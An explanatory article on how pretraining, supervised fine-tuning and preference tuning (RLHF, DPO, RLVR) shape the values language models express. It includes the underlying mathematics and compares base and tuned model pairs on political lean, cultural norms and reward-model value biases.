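# Whether preference tuning shapes the values that language models express, compared across model families

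## Training stages and expressed values

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing a probability for every word that could come next. Companies train these programs in several stages to make assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, uses trillions of words of existing text and produces a base model, which writes fluently but has not been trained to act as an assistant. All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with preference tuning, in which it learns from judgements that one answer is better than another. Researchers call an assistant trained through some or all of these later stages an instruction-tuned model.

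A base model and the assistant trained from it can answer a contested question differently. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The base model answers neutrally, while the same model after post-training answers in favour of immigration. Researchers disagree about which training stage gives a model its values. Some point to pretraining, some to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and some to preference tuning. A developer who wants different values in a model needs to know which stage is responsible in order to choose between changing the pretraining text, the example answers used in SFT, and the comparisons used in preference tuning.

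The dispute is about expressed values, the positions and priorities a model shows when it answers questions that call for judgement, whether or not it has inner convictions. The term excludes matters of fact. Bhatia and colleagues contrast the question above with "What is the current immigration rate?", which a model can answer correctly without taking a side.

### What the model learns from at each stage

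In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and training adjusts it towards the token that actually followed. Nobody marks the opinions in the text as good or bad. The model learns how often each follows a given beginning, so any leanings it picks up come from the mix of documents. The Allen Institute for AI has published a complete training pipeline, with the data and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources and academic PDFs, then a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and a final stage on long documents. The midtraining data already contain instructions and worked reasoning, which the team added to prepare the model for post-training.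 A base model today may therefore have seen a good deal of assistant-like text.

SFT applies the same kind of correction to different material. Each training item is a prompt with one finished answer, and training raises the probability of that answer token by token. The model sees no worse answer for comparison. It copies tone, format and opinion together, since nothing in the signal separates them. SFT datasets have grown from about 13,000 prompts for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 to more than 2.1 million for the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3. The share of answers that come from other models has also grown. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in older datasets with new ones from GPT-4.1.

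Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's comparisons of answers. The classic example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors first wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then ranked sets of four to nine model answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer changed so that it outputs a single score meant to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model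 gave each whole answer one score without any human judging it, and PPO shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores.

Those numbers reflect the judgement of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues say they fitted the model to the preferences of their labellers and researchers, and do not claim to have fitted it to human values more broadly. Their labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. During training, the team told them to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might cause harm. The labellers also noted whether an answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgement, but such answers were too rare for the team to compare models on them. Most requests were for tasks such as drafting and brainstorming, so most comparisons gave little evidence of preferences on contested questions.

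Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to do this by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Many open recipes now use DPO, often without human judges. In *Tülu 3*, an open post-training recipe for Llama 3.1 base models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) had a language model judge answers from their own SFT model against answers from other models. The Olmo 3 team built a large part of its data without any judge. They took the preferred answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen model, and assumed that the large model's answer was better.

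In an experiment on Olmo 3, further SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered a development model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, each paired with its weak counterpart, raised the average to 72.9. These benchmarks test reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following, so the result is not direct evidence about values. But it shows that DPO learns from the difference between the two answers in a pair, so a pair does not train the model on anything the two answers have in common.

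Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term Lambert and colleagues introduced, replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. In Tülu 3, a correct answer earns 10 points and any other answer earns none. The roughly 30,000 prompts in that recipe were mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints, so this strict form of RLVR does not directly reward views on topics such as immigration. Later work has used less strict checks. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also counts as a verifier a model that checks whether two mathematical expressions match, and the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 includes general chat, where a language model grades each answer's quality between 0 and 1. Such a grader can favour some expressed values over others. Olmo 3's algorithm builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several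 answers to one prompt and scores each relative to the group's average.

### Safety tuning is a kind of data

Safety tuning means training on harmful or sensitive requests, often with a refusal as the desired answer. Developers can include such requests in any stage of post-training, so it is a mistake to treat safety tuning as part of preference tuning. Tülu 3 has about 111,000 safety prompts in its SFT data and up to about 64,000 in its DPO data. The instruction-tuned Olmo 3 has about 110,000 and 27,000, respectively. The reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 have no safety category.

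The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model averaged 93.1 on six safety tests after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR. The model was already cautious before preference tuning began, and the later stages made it slightly less so. Someone who compared only the base model with the finished assistant might wrongly credit preference tuning for that caution.

Values that a developer trains on purpose change just as readily. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe how companies write down the behaviour they want, in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, and then train it into models through several methods, including RLHF. In their experiments, they trained models on single values from Anthropic's constitution, once with DPO and once with SFT.

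It is hard to say what one stage contributed because each stage starts from the checkpoint the previous one produced. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that a single training sequence cannot separate the effect of the current stage from what the model inherited. A model can also inherit from a sister model's training. The instruction-tuned Olmo 3, for example, began its SFT from a sister model that had already gone through SFT for long reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the training history of most commercial models. Lambert and colleagues counted that, in November 2024, none of the top 50 models on the public ranking ChatBotArena had publicly available post-training data.

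### The objective behind preference tuning

The mathematics of preference tuning shows exactly where the starting model enters. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of someone preferring $y_w$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

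$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With equal scores the chance is one half; with a lead of 1 it is about 73%. Training the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the loss

$$L_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all pairs in the data.

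The language model, $\pi$, then has to earn a high score without straying far from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model from which preference tuning starts (normally the SFT model):

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The average is over prompts and over answers from $\pi$. The second term is the KL penalty, and beta sets its weight. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are the same. The penalty is included because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, training would soon push the language model toward odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

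This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the solution, collect the terms of the objective for a single prompt. They rearrange to $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is at its best, namely zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$. In words: take the probability that the reference model gave an answer, multiply it by an exponential of the reward over beta, and rescale. (Some papers write beta the other way up. In Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, it multiplies the reward, so that a large beta there means a weak penalty.)

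Rafailov and colleagues got DPO by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. It cancels. What remains depends only on how far training has moved the log probability of each answer away from the reference model's. Call that shift $g$:

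$$g(y) = \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Putting $\beta\, g$ in the place of the reward in the reward model's loss leaves a loss on the language model itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a stronger adjustment for pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly.

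In theory, RLHF and DPO lead to the same end point. In practice the results can differ, partly because, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the model during training. RLVR in Tülu 3 uses the same objective, with the checking program's result as $r$, but Ettinger and colleagues left the KL penalty out of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage so that training could change the model more freely.

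### A worked example

Suppose that a reference model responds to a question about immigration with a supportive answer with probability 0.20, a neutral one with 0.70 and an opposing one with 0.10. If all answers with the same stance get the same reward, the solution above applies directly to the three stances.

If all three stances earn equal rewards, their probabilities stay the same however high the rewards are, because each is multiplied by the same factor and rescaling cancels it. If supportive answers instead earn 0.1 more than the others and beta is 0.1, the weight of support is multiplied by the exponential of 0.1/0.1, about 2.72, and rises from 0.20 to 0.544. The three weights then add up to 1.344, so the probability of support is 0.544/1.344, or about 0.40. With beta at 1, the factor is only about 1.11, and the probability of support barely changes.

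| Case | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Equal rewards, any beta | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Support earns 0.1 more, beta 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Support earns 0.1 more, beta 1 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Oppose earns 0.1 more, beta 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

In the last row, opposing answers have the same advantage that supportive answers had in the third row. They end at 0.23 rather than 0.40 because they started lower. Raising them to 0.40 would take an extra reward of about 0.18. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, because tuning only rescales the reference model's probabilities.

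The outcome therefore depends on three things: the starting model, the contrast in reward between stances, and beta. Competing accounts of where values come from emphasize different factors. Those who point to pretraining stress the starting model, because every later stage multiplies existing probabilities. Researchers who credit SFT also need it to have set the starting point, but their argument depends mainly on the reward contrast. If preferred and rejected answers take much the same stance, their rewards are nearly equal and the values from SFT survive. The case for preference tuning is stronger when beta is small. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward advantage of 0.1 means that people pick the supportive answer over the neutral one about 52.5% of the time. At a beta of 0.1, that slight preference doubles the share of supportive answers.

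Lambert and colleagues tried beta values between 0.01 and 0.05 when they ran PPO against a general reward model, and they used 0.05 for their final 8-billion-parameter RLVR model. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting training data, used a beta of 5 in its DPO run on Olmo 3. A beta a hundred times larger does not necessarily hold the model a hundred times more tightly, because only the ratio of reward to beta matters in the formula, and reward scales differ between set-ups. The losses also differ. The DPO variant in Tülu 3, for example, adjusts for the length of the answer, which changes the effect of a given beta.

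The formula also describes the model that training would produce if it fully optimized its objective. With a reward of 10 and a beta of 0.05, as in Tülu 3, that model would put almost all the probability on correct answers. Training did not produce such a model, and Lambert and colleagues stopped at earlier checkpoints, chosen by benchmark scores. The example indicates which way a model will move and what would make it move further, but it cannot predict the stance of a released assistant.

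### How researchers measure expressed values

This literature mostly defines values through behaviour. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues take their definition from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who saw values as standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge. Bhatia and colleagues treat a value as a hidden position that shows in the stances a model takes. For each topic, they collect answers to many questions, estimate the probability that each answer is supportive, opposed or neutral, and average the results. A model's value on immigration is then a list of three numbers, like a row of the table above. A value profile is a fuller list of a model's scores across a set of values or topics on one test.

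Four kinds of test produce most of the evidence.

- Survey questions: Liu, Xu and colleagues give a model multiple-choice items from OpinionQA, a collection built on American opinion polls, and count how often its choice matches the majority answer of one social group rather than another.
- Free answers sorted by stance: Bhatia and colleagues let the model write five answers to each of 550 open questions, and have GPT-4o label every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.
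- Forced choices between two values: Liu, Bhatia and colleagues use ConflictScope, a method for generating scenarios in which the model must take one of two actions, each of which a different value recommends.
- Word or answer probabilities: Christian and colleagues skip the conversation and read off the probability or the reward score that a model gives to single words, such as "freedom" or "love", as the answer to a question about the greatest thing ever.

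The choice of test affects what a study can find. A model that moves from supporting immigration to taking a neutral position will show a large change in open-ended answers, but perhaps none on a survey item that offers only "for" and "against". Word probabilities suit reward models and base models, which do not hold conversations, but a preference for one word over another is very different from a position on immigration policy.

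Base models are especially hard to test because they have not been trained to answer questions. Bhatia and colleagues add the word "Response:" to the prompt to elicit an answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues always start with SFT, because the model must first learn to give an option number where the test expects one. A difference between a base model and the assistant trained from it therefore partly reflects a change in how the model answers questions, as well as any change in values. The two are even harder to separate when the assistant has learned to decline sensitive questions.

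## How released models differ from their base models

Some developers, including Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen), Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute (Falcon), publish the parameters of both a base model and the assistant trained from it, so anyone can ask both the same questions and compare the answers. The two versions usually express different values. The change is most consistent on political questions, where the tuned versions move to the left in several model families. The direction of change depends on the model for broad values such as security or achievement, and for the weight given to personal choice against social custom.

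### Early tests of finished assistants

Research on the politics of chatbots grew quickly in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) lists five papers from 2023 and 2024 that tested models, mostly ChatGPT, using fixed answer options and found a lean to the left. Because these papers tested released models, they could not show whether the lean was already present after pretraining. Also in 2023, Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and others used opinion surveys to study cultural and moral values as well as political ones.

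Much of the early work relied on the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. Faulborn and colleagues object that the quiz's makers document little about how they wrote and tested its statements. Some statements have nothing obvious to do with politics ("Astrology accurately explains many things"), and others push the respondent towards an answer. GPT-3.5, for example, agreed with a quiz statement that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support. It also agreed with an academic survey's statement that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. The first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing, though both concern public assistance. Paul Röttger and colleagues also found in 2024 that models answer the quiz differently when they have to pick an option than when they write freely.

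### The leftward shift in politics

Faulborn and colleagues combined the quiz with politically relevant items from the World Values Survey, for a total of 89 statements. GPT-4 wrote two more versions of each statement, one reworded and one reversed to express the opposite political view. The researchers paired each version with ten openings, ranging from no introduction to a polite request for an opinion, which made 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models answered every prompt three times, almost always in free text. A classifier trained for the task labeled the 88,110 answers as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The researchers discarded about a third of the answers because the classifier's confidence was too low.

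Their score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right):

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{(A_R - D_R) - (A_L - D_L)}{2}$$

$A$ and $D$ are the shares of relevant answers that agree and disagree, and the subscripts stand for right-wing and left-wing statements. Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, while it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%. Its score is (−0.3 − 0.5)/2, or −0.4. A model that agrees with everything scores zero.

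The eleven models included four pairs of base and tuned versions: Falcon 7B, Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. The base models all scored around zero, and the tuned versions in all three families scored further to the left. No model scored clearly on the right, and the most left-leaning ones were about halfway to the end of the scale. The larger tuned Llama and Falcon models scored close to the smaller ones. The tuned models had nearly the same score on economic and cultural statements, while some base models leaned differently on the two.

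The leftward shift held up across the different prompt openings, although the base models' scores changed with the wording. Base Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right when the prompt asked it to "please respond". The chat version leaned left with both wordings. A base model's score near zero can therefore be an average of left-leaning and right-leaning answers rather than a steady moderate position.

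On the test Faulborn and colleagues used, GPT-4 scored close to the centre, while the older GPT-3.5 leaned clearly left. The researchers had no base version of either model, so they could not measure how far training had moved either one. But GPT-4's score shows that a released assistant does not always lean left, at least on this test.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, placed models on the same scale as real voters. They took policy questions on subjects such as abortion, gun control, health care and policing from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. They told each model to pretend to be a voter and answer "support" or "oppose". They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of answers that best captures the differences between respondents. For the 46 questions from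 2022, this combination accounts for 32% of the variation and separates Democrats from Republicans. Self-described strong Democrats average −3.06 on it, and strong Republicans about +4.2.

The team tested the base and tuned versions of three models in this way. Each version answered the questions five times with "support" listed first and five times with "oppose" first, and its most frequent answer to each question counted. They tried a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, but its base version always chose whichever option came first, so they left it out. The shifts in the other three all went towards the Democratic side:

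| Model | Shift on the 2022 questions | Shift on the 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The base models scored within about a point of voters who identify with neither party, except for Llama's on the 2022 questions, which already scored −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats. After tuning, all three models scored around −2.75 on the 2022 questions. On the 2024 questions, they scored between −1.84 and −2.66, close to the strong-Democrat average of −2.53.

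Llama shifted less because its base model started closer to where all three tuned models ended up, so its small shift does not mean that its post-training was milder. Working back from that common end point puts the other two base models slightly to the right of zero on the 2022 questions. The base models' scores therefore spanned more than two points, while the tuned models' scores were close together. If post-training had moved every model left by the same amount, the gaps between them would have remained.

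Aldahoul and colleagues also measured how mixed each model's answers were. They scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, then took the variance, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if every answer falls on the same side. With this scoring, the variance equals one minus the square of the average, so it reflects only how lopsided the answers are. The median voter had a variance of about 0.79. The base models were at least as mixed, while the tuned versions dropped to the level of strong partisans, who average 0.61, which means about 37 of 46 answers on one side. The researchers suggest that tuning may organise a model's positions into a more coherent profile, but this reads too much into the measure, because a model that starts with an even mix and moves far to the left will always have a lower variance.

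Aldahoul and colleagues conclude from the comparison that the alignment step introduces or greatly amplifies the partisan pattern, and that pretraining data is not the main source. The scores for Qwen and Falcon fit that conclusion well. The Llama scores are less convincing, because on the 2022 questions the base model's score was already more than half the released model's. They also describe the alignment step as training on human preference data, although their own definition includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as well as RLHF. Their scores therefore show that something after pretraining moved the models, but they don't establish that preference data was the cause.

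The researchers put the same questions to a wider set of released models, most of which had no base version for comparison. On the 2022 questions, all 41 models in this set scored on the Democratic side. This lean depends partly on the role in the prompt and also varies by topic, and a single left-right score averages over these differences. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most liberal when it answered as a voter and among the most conservative when it voted on bills as a member of Congress. Most models were to the left of strong Democrats on health care, government spending, climate and welfare, but between strong Democrats and strong Republicans on gun control, immigration and taxes. Mistral Large took liberal positions on abortion and immigration and a strongly conservative one on policing.

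### Personal preference against cultural norms

Political surveys cover only a small part of what people ask assistants to judge. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces PACT, a test in which a model must choose between following a cultural norm and allowing a personal preference that conflicts with it. In one scenario, a guest at a meal in India can wait for the host to begin, as custom suggests, or start while the food is still hot. PACT contains 318,720 such cases, built from two existing collections of norms. NormAd-ETI consists of short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, and CultureAtlas draws on Wikipedia for a wider range of customs in 149 countries.

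The researchers compared base and tuned versions in several families and found no common direction. Tuning made Llama 3.1 8B much more likely to allow the personal preference and Qwen 3 4B slightly more likely. It moved DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B the other way, towards following the norm, with the larger change in Mistral. The tuned models ended far apart, as their rates of allowing the personal preference show:

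| Tuned model | CultureAtlas | NormAd-ETI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 23.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.2% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The table shows how often each released model allows the personal preference, not how much tuning changed that rate. Qwen, for instance, still follows the norm in most cases, although tuning moved it slightly toward the personal preference. A model's results can also depend on the test material. DeepSeek allowed the personal preference in almost a quarter of the CultureAtlas cases but in hardly any from NormAd-ETI, and OLMo had the opposite pattern. Only the highest and lowest ranks are the same in both columns, with Llama allowing the preference most often and Mistral least often.

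Llama's answers also depended on what the other person in the scenario wanted. On NormAd-ETI, it allowed the personal preference in 35.4% of cases where only the person acting wanted to depart from the norm, and in 75.0% where both people did. Mistral kept to the norm almost regardless of what the other person wanted. The contrast persisted in larger models, with Llama at 70 billion parameters allowing the preference in 29.0% of cases and Mistral at 24 billion in 1.6%. Across the tuned models, the choice of model affected the rate far more than the age or gender of the people in the scenario, which changed it by less than two percentage points.

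A shift towards allowing personal preferences can bring a model closer to one group of people and further from another, so neither direction is an improvement in itself. Borah and colleagues asked 200 people from five countries what they would do in some of the scenarios. The share of choices for the personal option ranged from 23% among participants from the United States to 42% among those from Brazil. People agreed least about scenarios set in their own country.

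To explain the split, Borah and colleagues looked at what developers publish about their models. Meta describes SFT and RLHF aimed at helpfulness and safety, which might train a model to treat a person's stated wish as a legitimate goal. Mistral AI and DeepSeek describe little more than instruction fine-tuning. The researchers present this link between training and behavior as a correlation, and it fits only loosely. Alibaba's description of Qwen stresses instruction-following more than human preferences, yet Qwen moved in the same direction as Llama. OLMo 2 went through both SFT and DPO, but the tuned model still followed the norm in most cases.

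Training on preference data gives no general reason to expect a model to side with personal preferences in PACT. Whether it does depends on which answers the judges favoured, and a judge could well prefer an answer that recommends following the local custom. The shared word "preference" may make preference tuning look like a stronger explanation than it is.

### Broad values in Qwen, Llama and BLOOM

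*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 106 models, including the largest collection of base and tuned pairs. The researchers placed each of 242 World Values Survey questions in 625 different situations, for about 150,000 queries per model. They then converted the answers into scores on the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include power, achievement, security, tradition and benevolence.

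The conversion involves a good deal of interpretation. A majority vote among five language models determined which values each question was taken to measure. All five linked a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, though Schwartz's benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people close to oneself, seems at least as good a match. The scores can still show that two models answer differently, but a label such as "stimulation" may not mean what a reader would expect.

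To compare models, Zhang and colleagues drew the ten-dimensional profiles on a flat map with UMAP, a technique that keeps similar profiles near each other. They located each model on the map by a distance and an angle, and they read the angle as a deviation from the direction of a human reference. The following pairs give an idea of the range:

| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Angle, base | Angle, tuned |
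|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.07 | 4.45 | 8.6° | 64.1° |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 6.38 | 2.90 | 5.5° | 8.2° |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 2.41 | 10.60 | 9.0° | 65.9° |
| Qwen 3 4B | 6.36 | 0.85 | 0.2° | 5.2° |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.02 | 3.84 | 9.5° | 10.9° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.70 | 7.74 | 6.1° | 12.6° |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.35 | 0.87 | 8.0° | 89.4° |

The direction of change varies even within one family. Among the 18 Qwen pairs, the distance grew in nine and shrank in nine, by amounts between 0.11 and 8.20. Among the six Llama pairs, it grew in four and shrank in two. The distance changed by less than 0.2 for both Llama 2 models and by 6.03 for Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Qwen 3 generation alone, the smallest model's distance rose by more than eight units, while the 4-billion-parameter model's fell by more than five.

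A model can move far on the map with little change in its distance from the origin. The distance for Qwen 2.5 7B rose by only about 0.4, but its angle changed by more than 55 degrees. If both versions' figures use the same origin and reference direction, trigonometry puts them at least 4 units apart. On the same assumption, Llama 2 7B moved very little, since neither its distance nor its angle changed much. UMAP stretches some regions and compresses others, so the units have no meaning outside the map and cannot show whether tuning changed general values more than political ones.

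Zhang and colleagues write that tuning moves Qwen models almost directly towards the human reference but moves Llama models away from it, though less so in newer ones. Their figures do not support this. In 12 of the 18 Qwen pairs, the tuned model has a larger angle than its base model. The Llama angles stay almost constant in Llama 2 and Llama 3 and are largest in Llama 3.2, one of the newest generations they tested. It is safer to conclude that the effect varies by generation and size as well as by family.

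The third family is BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022. Zhang and colleagues show one 7-billion-parameter BLOOM pair alongside pairs from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. In all three pairs, the tuned model's answers to the 625 situations cover a different and smaller region of the map than the base model's. The direction of the shift differs between pairs.

### What recurs across model families

The two political comparisons cover seven pairs of models from four families, and in every family the tuned versions are to the left of their base models. The developers are based in the United States, France, the United Arab Emirates and China, so the pattern is not limited to American companies. It also appears with both methods used. Faulborn and colleagues classified free answers to statements from an online quiz and an international survey, while Aldahoul and colleagues counted one-word answers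 to questions about American policy.

The seven pairs provide less evidence than seven independent experiments would, because developers train on similar material and many of the example answers in open post-training datasets come from other companies' assistants. A political lean in one widely copied assistant could therefore appear in several families. All seven pairs also date from 2023 and 2024, and of those whose size is known, all but one have 13 billion parameters or fewer. This makes them weak evidence of how far post-training shifts the values expressed by the largest models of 2026, most of which have no public base version.

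The tuned models also tend to give more consistent answers. Faulborn and colleagues found that changes in wording affected most tuned models less than their base models, and the tuned models on Zhang and colleagues' map vary less across situations. Some values that seem new in a tuned model may be tendencies that its base model showed only under certain prompts and that the tuned model shows under nearly all of them.

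Released models do not differ from their base models in a consistent direction when choosing between cultural norms and personal preferences. Mistral 7B is the clearest example. It moved left in the political test, as Llama did, but towards cultural norms in PACT, where Llama moved away from them. The two tests used different versions of Mistral 7B, so the comparison is not exact. Even so, it counts against the idea that post-training makes models more liberal in general, because views on American policy and deference to custom seem to shift separately.

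This difference limits how much a single explanation can cover. An explanation of the political shift has to involve something that many developers' post-training has in common, while an explanation of the norms trade-off has to involve something that differs between them, such as the choice of example answers or the instructions given to judges. Each base model's existing values could contribute to both results by affecting how far post-training has to move the model.

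### What a comparison of two versions leaves open

All these comparisons test a model only before and after post-training, so they show the net shift but not how much each stage contributed. Qwen's 3.4-point shift on the 2022 voter questions could come entirely from SFT or entirely from preference tuning. SFT could also have moved the model five points to the left, and later training could have moved it back 1.6. Such partial reversals do happen. Tülu 3's safety scores, for example, fell slightly in the training after SFT.

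Comparing families does not isolate the effect of preference tuning, because each family is tuned differently. Meta describes SFT and RLHF for Llama 3.1, Ai2 used SFT and DPO for OLMo 2, and Mistral AI mentions only instruction fine-tuning for its 7B model. If expressed values change more in one family than in another, the cause could be an additional stage, different data in the same stage, or a different base model. Separating these possibilities requires checkpoints saved between stages, or experiments that change one stage while keeping the others fixed.

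## The case that pretraining sets the values

A finished assistant may get most of its values from pretraining even if it differs from its base model. Researchers who hold this view think of a base model as having many attitudes at once, some more probable than others. They argue that later training selects some of these attitudes and makes the model express them more consistently. The formula for preference tuning fits this view because it rescales the reference model's probabilities. The difference in data also fits, since preference datasets are many orders of magnitude smaller than pretraining datasets.

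Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a theory from 2026, holds that a model learns human-like characters in pretraining, because to predict text well it has to learn how people of many kinds write. A base model can already use these characters to play an assistant when given a question in the form of a dialogue. Post-training then promotes knowledgeable and helpful replies and suppresses harmful or ineffective ones, but the model is still playing a character. *The persona selection model* leaves open how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains.

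The best-developed evidence for selection comes from reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answer. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments that give a base model and its reinforcement-learning version several attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. With few attempts the trained version does better, but with many attempts the base model often catches up, because it could already solve those problems, though rarely. In other experiments, researchers varied the pretraining data and found that the same reinforcement learning then amplified different behaviours. *Select and Improve* (2026) adds that training can teach a model to use different strategies for different types of problem, rather than a single dominant one, if the pretraining data contained those strategies.

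This account is harder to apply to values, because a base model can usually produce every stance on a contested question. Base Llama 2 7B, for example, switched sides when the wording of the prompt changed. If every stance is already available, later training trivially selects among them, and the people who choose the later data could still decide which one the model expresses. The pretraining view is substantial only if base models lean in different directions and those differences survive identical later training.

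### What reward models inherit

A reward model is a modified language model, so it begins with whatever that language model has learned. In 2025, Brian Christian and colleagues used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data. The one built from Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built from Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". Across all ten, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked the tokens.

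The 2026 study measured this difference more systematically in ten leading reward models, six based on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. This time they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled to study values in language, rather than the whole vocabulary. One dictionary, the Big Two, lists words for agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "ability"), and for communion, which concerns relationships ("family", "friendship"). For each reward model and prompt, the researchers took the median rank of the words in each category.

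When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a model that simply favored certain words would rank them highly for either question. Cohen's d was 0.40 to 0.43, so the gap between the averages was about four-tenths of the typical spread within the groups. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random value from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap a good deal.

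Llama-based reward models favour agency over communion only by comparison with Gemma-based ones. In a separate search of the tokens that both families share, the ten highest-scoring answers from the Llama-based models included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. For the Gemma-based models, the averages were five and zero.

The second dictionary sorts words by five moral concerns, and its results are less clear. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But only the difference for care reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, which looks more like a habit of word choice than a value.

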